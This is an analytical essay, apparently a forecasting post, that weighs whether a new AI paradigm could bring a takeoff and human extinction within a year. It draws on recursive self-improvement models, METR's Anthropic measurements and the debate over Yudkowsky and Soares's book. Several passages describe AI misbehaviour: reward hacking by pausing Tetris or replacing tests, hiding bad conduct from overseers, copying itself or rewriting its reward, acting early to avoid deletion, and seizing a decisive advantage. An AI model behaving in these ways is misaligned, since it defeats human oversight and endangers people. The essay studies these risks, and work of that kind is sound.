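Forecasters speak of a "hardware overhang" when a new method arrives and the computing power it needs already exists. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that a new AI paradigm would benefit from one, because companies have already done the scaling up that took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

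His own list of landmarks suggests that scaling wasn't the only thing that took time, since training on human feedback didn't come until 2022. A new method might also need a second idea like that before it was very useful, and a large stock of chips would help researchers find one only by making experiments easier to run.

The numbers support his claim about scaling. If a company owned a million H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could repeat GPT-4's training computation in 14 hours. The lower estimate of what a human brain computes by adulthood, 3 × 10²³ operations, would take about 12 minutes. The higher estimate, 10¹⁸ operations a second for 30 years, would take 27 days. A real training run would not divide so neatly among a million chips, and a system that has to act and wait for results can't fit 30 years of experience into 12 minutes. But even if much of the computation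 were wasted, the company could make a full-scale attempt without building anything first.

Whether it would do so is less certain, because Alexander also argues that leading laboratories won't risk their money on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. A small trial would be easy to arrange. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. With 1% of the million chips, a team could complete one human lifetime of computation in 21 hours on the lower estimate, but would need seven and a half years on the higher one. So if the method needs little computation, a few enthusiasts could prove that it works. If it needs a lot, the company's leaders would have to take chips away from customers and from the next LLM before anyone had seen the method succeed.

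### How many copies could run

The method would also have to run efficiently on the chips. LLMs do so partly because many users share one set of weights, which a chip can read from memory once and apply to many conversations. If every copy of a new system kept learning separately, each would need its own weights and that saving would disappear. A copy that stored one byte for each of the brain's 150 trillion connections would need 150 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,900 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

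The table shows how many copies could run at human speed on a million H100s.

| What one copy needs | H100s per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming chip, at 10¹⁴ operations a second (Byrnes's guess) | 0.25 | 4 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 0.75 | 1.3 million |
| 150 terabytes of memory | 1,900 | 530 |
| 10¹⁸ operations a second | 2,500 | 400 |

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs almost as soon as the first one exists. Even on his guess about how much computation the brain does, 100 million copies would need 25 million H100s. On the highest estimate in the table, those chips would run only 10,000 copies. Ten thousand copies would still be a formidable research staff, but they could not take over most of the world's work.

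The overhang therefore matters most if the new method needs little computation. Byrnes's forecast hardly depends on the overhang for reaching superintelligence, since he thinks a few chips would be enough. In his view, it mainly affects what happens afterwards. He also doesn't assume that a superintelligence would wait for its owners to supply more chips. He lists chips that nobody has secured, and whose rental price nobody has yet bid up, among the opportunities open to it.

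### When AI research feeds on itself

Researchers at Forethought, who study how AI might speed up its own development, describe the feedback with a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency doubles when software reaches the same capability with half the computation. Cumulative research input is all the research done so far.

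Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements also become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r.

If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time cumulative research grows 1.41-fold. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes two months, the next three take about six weeks, one month and three weeks.

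If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to grow fourfold for each doubling. Twice as many researchers then have four times as much to do, so successive doublings take two, four, eight and 16 months. AI is still improving itself, but progress slows. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

The next table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain. Greenblatt imagined an early brain-like AI that was inefficient by about that factor, but nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

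| r | Ten doublings if the first takes two months | If the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 170 years | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 4.1 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12.6 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 6.6 months | 20 months |

So an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff in under a year. The timing also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, and how far there is to go. Taken literally, the model gives infinitely many doublings in under seven months when r is 2 and the first doubling takes two months. Software must reach some limit before then, and r would fall as software approached it.

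### Experiments and human attention

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and doubling their number doesn't double the number of chips. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling only the researchers raises research effort 1.41-fold. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency then takes 26% longer than the last, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. Ten doublings take nearly six years instead of about a year.

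Better algorithms should relieve some of this pressure, because they also reduce the number of chips that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a team can test an idea on a model of the same ability with half the chips. This helps less with ideas that only work at the largest scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important ideas are of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

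Human supervision can also slow research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people still have to do 20% of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process only five times faster. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company that trusted its agents enough to let them continue without that input could remove much of the delay, so this limit could disappear quite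 suddenly.

### What the models say about one year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when AI has fully automated AI research, and let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. By these estimates, the probability of the eight years of progress in one that Ruthenis's critic wanted is between 20% and 60%. The estimates assume that AI can do all the research, but they don't require a breakthrough beyond LLMs.

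In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, released a model that divides the takeoff into stages. AI first automates coding, which speeds up research until experiments become the bottleneck. After that, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Takeoff is fast if each round of progress improves AI's taste by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Otherwise it can take many years. A one-year takeoff is still possible in this model despite the bottleneck, because researchers with better taste learn more from the same chips.

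Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if companies stop adding people and chips. Whether it happens depends on a product of three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the same as r and which they put at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year
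- the rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when software becomes 2.7 times more efficient, which is about 6.5

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each index point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain the acceleration but has been getting stronger.

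Their result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. They list several other estimates, and the table below shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
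| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (including post-training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (the highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% would be enough, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms had also improved tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year. It has risen by about 15, much closer to the 17 or so expected from threefold progress.

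Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which an acceleration could begin and then stall. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If AI could optimise only half the cost of training, making that half a thousand times cheaper would only roughly halve the total. AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving nearly as much at practical work in the wider world. A company's own research could then take off while the company was still far from superintelligence as Byrnes defines it.

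### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figures use a scale developed by Epoch AI, on which "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached the top level, at which AI identifies a problem and carries out the solution without human involvement. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

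These figures describe how the work gets done, not how fast the models improve. Until November, public evidence of a faster pace was weak, and Epoch AI's index showed roughly steady progress since 2024. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

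METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

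The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Zvi adds that the acceleration is clear only with models Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders can't check those models, and Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

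The choice of index could matter too. METR used Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's version. He considers coding and agent skills more relevant to a feedback loop. But a narrow growth spurt would also show up first in those skills.

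Estimates based on individual productivity are much higher and less reliable. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

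Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That takeoff would come from LLMs, without the breakthrough in the forecast. But a doubling can also be read another way. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each gain in AI leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large (9% × 6.5), so the whole series, including the original gain, adds up to about 2.4 times the original. Progress could therefore settle at more than twice its unassisted pace, and stay there for as long as companies kept adding people and chips, without becoming self-sustaining.

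So METR's finding is roughly what a feedback loop still too weak to sustain itself would produce. A second doubling, to four times the unassisted pace, would be stronger evidence for Cotra's extrapolation. Reaching and holding that pace would require each gain to produce another at least 0.75 times as large, not far below the ratio of 1 at which the process sustains itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

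### AI researchers and a new method

All these estimates of r come from methods that people have studied for years. A new method would start with little cumulative research behind it, so the first doublings of that research would take little work. Suppose people have done 100 person-years of work on a method when it starts to look promising, and a company then assigns it AI systems equivalent to 10,000 researchers. After a year, cumulative research would have grown about 100-fold, or 6.7 doublings. The method would become about 100 times more efficient if r is 1, and ten times more efficient even if r is 0.5. If the same workforce spent the year on an older method with 100,000 person-years behind it, cumulative research would grow by only 10%.

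A new method could therefore improve very quickly at first even if r were below 1 and the method contributed nothing to its own development. This makes a short takeoff more plausible than it would seem from past breakthroughs, because no earlier method had such a workforce ready to develop it. But 10,000 researchers may duplicate each other's work, and they can't finish a two-month training run in a day. They could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of research in about 26 hours, after which the length of the takeoff would depend almost entirely on how many training runs had to be done one after another.

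The current AI workforce might also be badly suited to the job. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea can require an expensive training run. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that remains true, the 10,000 AI researchers might not find the new method themselves, though they would be excellent at tuning it once somebody had found it.

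### Whether LLMs would find their own successor

People who expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence say that if a new paradigm is necessary, LLM agents will discover it during their ordinary research. The switch to it would then be one more step in a continuous process, in a world that already had very capable AI.

This would bring the breakthrough forward. With one breakthrough every nine years on average, the steady-rate model used earlier gave a 33% chance of one before 2030 and a 45% chance of one in the 2030s. If AI had doubled that rate from May 2026 onwards, the chances would be 55% before 2030 and 40% in the 2030s. The most likely time would then be before 2030.

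In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagrees with the prediction. He expects LLMs to help researchers as search engines and programming libraries do, and doesn't think they will be fundamentally different from the useful tools researchers have always had. He also isn't sure he would care if LLMs did find the new paradigm almost by themselves. Most safety researchers are already working on the dangers of LLMs, which he considers the lesser problem, and he wants to discuss what happens after the new paradigm arrives.

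His view of LLMs as tools has become harder to hold since he published it in June 2025. LLMs have led a quarter of one company's research under supervision, which no search engine has done. But people still choose the research priorities, and the measurements don't show an LLM producing an idea as important as the transformer. A tool that doubled the pace of research would still shorten the wait for a breakthrough, even if people came up with the idea.

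His other reply is partly right, since who discovers the new method doesn't determine how fast it will improve. If a brain-like algorithm goes from useless to superhuman in a few weeks of training, it will do so whether a graduate student or an LLM wrote the code.

But if LLMs could invent a new paradigm, the world would already differ from today's more than Byrnes expects. LLMs would be doing much of the world's intellectual work, so the jump to superintelligence would be smaller. The discovery would also probably happen inside a large company, where the agents and most of the chips are, and the company might have records of what the agents had tried. The last step could still take only weeks, but before then governments and companies would have had to deal for some time with AI that could do original research.

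## Whether everyone would die, and how soon

For everyone to be dead within a year of the discovery, as Ruthenis predicts, three things must be true besides a fast takeoff. The new system has to be indifferent to whether people live. It has to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which it could defeat or take over all its competitors, including governments. And it has to use that position to kill everyone within months. An AI that cared about people might take over the world and protect them, and an indifferent one might take over and leave people alone, or kill them 20 years later.

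The invented probability of 0.5 used earlier for "everyone dies" is therefore also a product. If indifference, advantage and a quick extinction were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.79 to give 0.5. If their probabilities were instead 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the product would be 0.11, and the whole forecast would fall from 8% to about 2%.

The best-known argument that everyone would die is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but he came to believe that one would probably be a disaster. Soares is the institute's president. According to a LessWrong *Book Review*, their title omits some conditions, and they mean that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything close to current techniques, under anything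 like present conditions. The reviewer agrees, but would add "probably". Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) bears more directly on the forecast because it is about the brain-like AI that he expects to replace LLMs.

### Why a superintelligence might not care about people

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts a network's weights until it performs well, and nobody can write concern for people into those weights by hand. A system that keeps succeeding at hard tasks will behave as though it wants things, but these may not be what its trainers intended. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, and then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a world full of flourishing people would almost never be the most efficient way to satisfy the odd wants that training might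 produce.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want anything. The reviewer admits that an Anthropic experiment may be evidence against this objection. Models grading transcripts were told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would bring the punishment instead, they gave positive grades 3% of the time. The models apparently put something ahead of grading accurately, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although wanting to spare somebody a punishment is very human.

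Clara Collier makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025). She points out that Yudkowsky had concluded that AI would have alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. She argues that if he reaches the same conclusion whether people grow AI or write it, how AI is made can't be the real reason. She adds that today's most capable systems learn from human text, which contains human values, and that their failures have had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back. Even "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, and developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

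Her evidence comes from chatbots in 2025, which had little power over anyone. She agrees that the methods that kept them under control might not work on more capable and independent systems.

### Imitation and reward

Byrnes accepts that much of LLMs' decency comes from human text. He thinks this makes their good behaviour a poor guide to how the next kind of AI would act.

Byrnes bases his explanation on how much of an LLM's ability comes from pretraining. In an example that he calls somewhat made up, an LLM's chance of proving a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Counted in powers of ten, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement. He concludes that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people.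 People who write kindly are usually not preparing to betray someone, so a model that copies their kindness usually isn't either.

A brain-like AI would not copy people in this way. Byrnes gives the example of someone with no social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it only if he already wants some. Most people would also feel a slight pull to fit in, or pity the man if he looked sad. Byrnes thinks evolution built those feelings into the brain's reward system. A planner without them would see people as complicated mechanisms to exploit, though it could still understand their feelings, as a hunter can understand an animal's.

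The AI's own goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores its performance. Programmers often get this code wrong. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever, and a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can replace them with tests that always pass. Developers could instead train a network to recognise good behaviour and use its output as the reward. Byrnes replies that such a reward can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", and that a powerful learner would end up following the second rule.

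Correcting the system afterwards would not always work. When a planner considers a new plan, it relies on its learned estimate of the reward, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Usually the next reward corrects a bad estimate. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late.

This argument is more specific than the book's, and Collier's objection about human text doesn't apply to it, because it concerns a system that doesn't imitate human text. But it depends on developers leaving imitation out. Greenblatt expects them to use LLMs as components of any new method, as they did in AlphaProof, and some of the decency might then carry over. Byrnes thinks it would fade as reinforcement learning took over. He applies the same reasoning to LLMs, and says that if they ever reach AGI, it will probably be by losing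 the features that now keep them fairly safe.

### Giving an AI human-like social motives

Most people care about at least some other people, and Byrnes thinks they learn to through the same kind of algorithm that worries him. He guesses that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If researchers found those lines, they could write something similar for an AI. Much of his work is an attempt to find them.

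Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped human behaviour in two stages. Evolution first selected drives such as hunger, and each person's brain then learned from them. Byrnes expects programmers to choose an AI's drives directly, which removes one stage at which things can go wrong. But he says nobody yet knows what reward function to write so that the AI won't try to kill everyone.

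A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* thought it sounded like a decent plan to build many brilliant AIs as kind as the kindest 5% of people and more or less let them run the world. That would be better than the alternative Byrnes describes. But people have never had to stay kind while becoming far more intelligent than everyone around them, and a brain-like AI would keep learning and changing after its developers had tested it.

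An AI with kind motives might also build a successor that lacks them. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, one reader compared a rule against personally killing anyone to a dislike of picking up insects. Someone who dislikes picking them up may happily build a machine to do it, and an AI that disliked killing might likewise build a successor without that dislike. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that a person who really valued honesty and loyalty would want a successor to value them too, and would not look for loopholes. The first reader accepted this for an AI that already held such values robustly, but said that nobody knows how to give an AI such values. The disagreement is therefore more about whether developers can instil good motives than about whether those motives would last.

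The claim that the breakthrough would soon kill everyone looks much less likely to be true if Byrnes finds his lines of code in 2028, the breakthrough comes in 2033, and its developers know about his work, believe it and use it.

### Whether safety work would carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Developers can learn from failures while an AI is too weak to take over, but the first AI that could take over has opportunities that no earlier AI had. If it turns out to be hostile, humanity can't try again.

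The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote a critical review of the book, thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand by testing AIs in many environments. One reader replied that researchers can't test an AI in the environment that matters, where it has a real chance to seize power. A simulated chance is informative only if the AI can't tell that it is simulated.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* insists that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill answered in the comments that this leaves the main question open. He said researchers may have help from AIs near human level, and may gain time by restricting untrusted AIs or even making deals with them. He asked how anyone could be confident that all of this together would fall short, and said he still didn't see the argument.

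A common proposal is to have a weaker AI that people trust supervise a stronger one that they don't. For brain-like AI, Byrnes says he wouldn't know how to make even the weaker one trustworthy, and he doubts that it could do the job. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. To judge one of its decisions, the supervisor would need to know what the stronger AI had learned in that time, so checking one decision in a thousand would be hardly easier than checking them all. Learning the same things might also change the supervisor's own motives.

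Greenblatt thinks many of today's methods would transfer fairly directly to a new kind of AI. He mentions training on human feedback, interpretability (working out what a network is doing from its internal activity) and control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is hostile). Control seems the most likely to transfer, since it doesn't depend on the AI having learned good behaviour from people, but it gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than the people who designed the restrictions.

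The time researchers have matters at least as much as which methods transfer. On the earlier figures, a two-year takeoff would allow about 12 training runs, and a takeoff within a single run would allow no second attempt. Byrnes adds that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to safety research, turning it into a superintelligence would be easier than making it safe. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* was more hopeful, expecting developers to add reinforcement learning, long-term memory and continual learning to LLMs one at a time, which would let researchers develop safety methods on systems with most of the dangerous features. The commenter still called the last step, when all the features come together, "pretty scary".

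### Gaining a decisive advantage

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group with a few chips could create a threat to every government on Earth, because a superintelligence could exploit what he calls "free energy". He means opportunities to gain money or power that nobody has taken yet, such as badly secured computers, profitable trades that nobody has noticed and people whom nobody has yet manipulated. Opportunities depend on who is looking, so a world with nothing left for a clever person to exploit might still have plenty for a superintelligence.

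Christiano thinks earlier AIs could use up these opportunities first. In the gradual takeoff he predicts, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. By the time a hostile new AI arrived, many other capable AIs would already have secured the computers and made the trades.

Byrnes doesn't think this would work. He argues that even if mediocre AGIs had been widely used for five years, a system equivalent to a million very fast geniuses would find openings they had missed. Adding a stage or two in between would not help, he says, because at least one of the jumps would still be big enough. His argument is convincing if the jumps are as large as he expects, but less so if LLMs are already doing original research when the new method arrives, because the new AI's lead over its rivals would then be much smaller.

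Collier thinks the book has a gap here, because Yudkowsky and Soares depend on a fast takeoff but spend only two sentences of the introduction on it. She notes that even *AI 2027* forecasts several competing AIs growing more powerful over years, with many chances to catch them misbehaving. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff. He has a point, because an AI could also overtake humanity slowly. But Collier answers that without a sudden jump, it is very hard to be certain of doom or to believe there will be only one chance to get things right.

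Her objection matters less to Ruthenis's forecast than to the book. In the forecast, the chance that everyone dies is conditional on a takeoff in under a year, so anyone estimating it has already assumed the sudden jump. MacAskill's view matters less to the forecast for the same reason. His best guess is that once AI fully automates its own research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger jump, and says his more modest expectation may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some of his colleagues. If he assumed the larger jump, his estimate of the danger would presumably rise.

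People might also get a warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI may have reason not to wait. If its developers are going to replace it in a few months, it could prefer a small chance of success now to certain deletion. It might also overestimate its chances. Failed attempts by weak AIs would alert governments and give them a reason to act. Such attempts are most likely when developers release a long series of models, each a little better than the last, and least likely when a single training run takes AI from unimpressive to superhuman.

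The remaining hope is that good AIs would defend people against bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AIs would often fail, because attack can be easier than defence, defenders have limited resources, and people might not trust even a good AI with the powers it needed. He therefore considers much more drastic measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

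Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do roughly that. According to Collier, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She writes that more mainstream AI safety organisations think governments couldn't put this into practice, and that it would wreck the world economy if they did. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s would be enough, the limit would only just cover the dangerous project. If he is right that one gaming chip could be enough, the limit wouldn't cover it at all.

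A decisive advantage could also save people. A well-meaning AI might use its advantage to stop anyone from building a hostile rival, then hand power back to a human institution. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously, although he thinks staking the whole future on one system is terrifying.

### From takeover to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that had taken over could kill people without hating them. It could find better uses for the land, energy and matter that people depend on, and people would remain a threat because they might build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the suggestions that it might spare people because they would be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets, or because it would not care enough to kill them. In their view, an AI with alien purposes would no more keep people flourishing than we make sure our houses contain a prime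 number of stones.

The comparison fits well if the AI's purposes are arbitrary, but less well if the AI has learned from people and picked up some concern for them, even in a distorted form. Christiano has argued that very slight concern could be enough for it to spare them, because keeping eight billion people alive would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. His estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023) reflect this. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, so on his numbers a takeover is about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them.

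An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them during the struggle for control, even if it would have been willing to spare them afterwards. A purely reward-driven planner of the kind Byrnes fears might not care about them at all. Both the chance of a takeover and the chance of surviving one therefore depend on how much of human values the system acquires, which is uncertain.

### How soon an AI could do without people

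Computers need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement chips, and people currently provide all of these. An AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop running. Byrnes calls this the "murder-suicide" objection and discusses two answers to it in *Foom & Doom 1*.

In the slower version, the AI manoeuvres its way into power, the world keeps building chips and robots for a few decades, and then humanity goes extinct. This is coherent, but it would make Ruthenis's deadline wrong by decades. Byrnes himself believes in a faster version, in which AIs could kill everyone "after very little prep work" and then rebuild industry from what was left. He thinks this is more plausible if the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. As calculated earlier, that number could be thousands of times too high.

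The AI would not need new chips straight away. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that faults in chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would fail each year, and half would still be working after seven and a half years. Electricity is a much more urgent problem, because the AI would need workers from the first day to give constant attention to grids and power stations, many of which need regular deliveries of fuel.

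Those workers would have to be robots. Byrnes notes that remote-controlled robots are already capable and fairly cheap. If a brain-like AI learned to operate them as quickly as he expects, it would have the skill but too few robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a single job, so they can't drive to a substation and replace a part.

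On the other hand, an AI wouldn't have to run the whole economy. It could abandon farming, housing, schools and nearly all the other work people do for one another. But it would still need some very long supply chains. Making advanced chips takes extremely pure chemicals, precise optics and machines with parts from thousands of suppliers in many countries. Each supplier has suppliers of its own, and much of what their employees know has never been written down.

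Suppose an independent industry would need 100 million versatile robots, and that robots help build more robots. The table shows how long it would take to reach that number. All the figures are invented to illustrate what a short deadline requires.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Starting from 100,000 | Starting from 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 10 months |
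| 6 months | 5 years | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Ruthenis's year also has to include the takeoff. If that took nine months, only three would remain, and a stock of 100,000 robots would have to double about every nine days. The danger of a quick extinction would be much greater if people had already built tens of millions of robots for their own purposes, which they might have done by the late 2030s.

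Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the table assumes ordinary factories. In the fictional takeover in their book, the AI develops tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond, which would make most existing industry unnecessary. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this quickly, since that depends on how much it could work out by thinking and how much it would have to learn from slow experiments with real materials. Forecasts that everyone would die within months rely on it being able to, unlike forecasts that everyone would die eventually.

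Even an AI that could attack early would have a reason to wait, because it could gain more by seeming helpful as long as people kept the power on and built the robots. In the book's story too, the AI relies on human labour until machines can replace the workers. Extinction could come sooner if the AI cared about some goal more than its own survival, or misjudged how much it needed people. Both are real possibilities, but neither follows from the argument that the AI would be extremely intelligent.

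### What people estimate

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes put his probability of doom at 90% if he had to pick a number, but said the figure needed many caveats about what it meant. He gave no separate figure for extinction or for death within a year. He has trouble imagining how things could go well, but said this was partly a fact about him and not only about the world. He compared the situation to a film in which the hero looks trapped three-quarters of the way through, except that in real life nobody can be sure that someone will think of a way out. He also thought people should keep trying whatever the odds.

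MacAskill has given a far lower estimate of existential risk from AI, 1% to 10%, "though it depends on what exactly you mean by that", and describes a range of 1% to 40% as high but not extremely high. He favours doing many things that each help a little, including slowing the takeoff. Another unpersuaded reader, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, praises the book's explanation of the basic danger but finds that it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

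Larger surveys also give lower figures than Byrnes does. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left.

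| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2026 | "Doom", without a precise definition | 90% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| MacAskill | Existential risk from AI | 1–10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
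| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The two questions to AI researchers show how much the wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different researchers answered each question, and both groups may have lacked firm views. Disempowerment also covers futures where everyone survives.

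Christiano's 20% is the only estimate in the table that covers a set period after an AI milestone, in this case ten years. It also includes deaths without a takeover, such as those in wars fought with AI-designed weapons. Surveys rarely cover death within a year of a breakthrough, and none of the figures above is conditional on a new method and a rapid takeoff.

Someone can therefore hold a low overall estimate and a high conditional one. Suppose they put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance of a new method followed by a takeoff in under a year at 10%, and think that half of the total risk comes from that scenario. The chance of extinction in that scenario is then 25%. If there is only a one-in-five chance that such an extinction would happen within the year, the probability for Ruthenis's last link is 5%.
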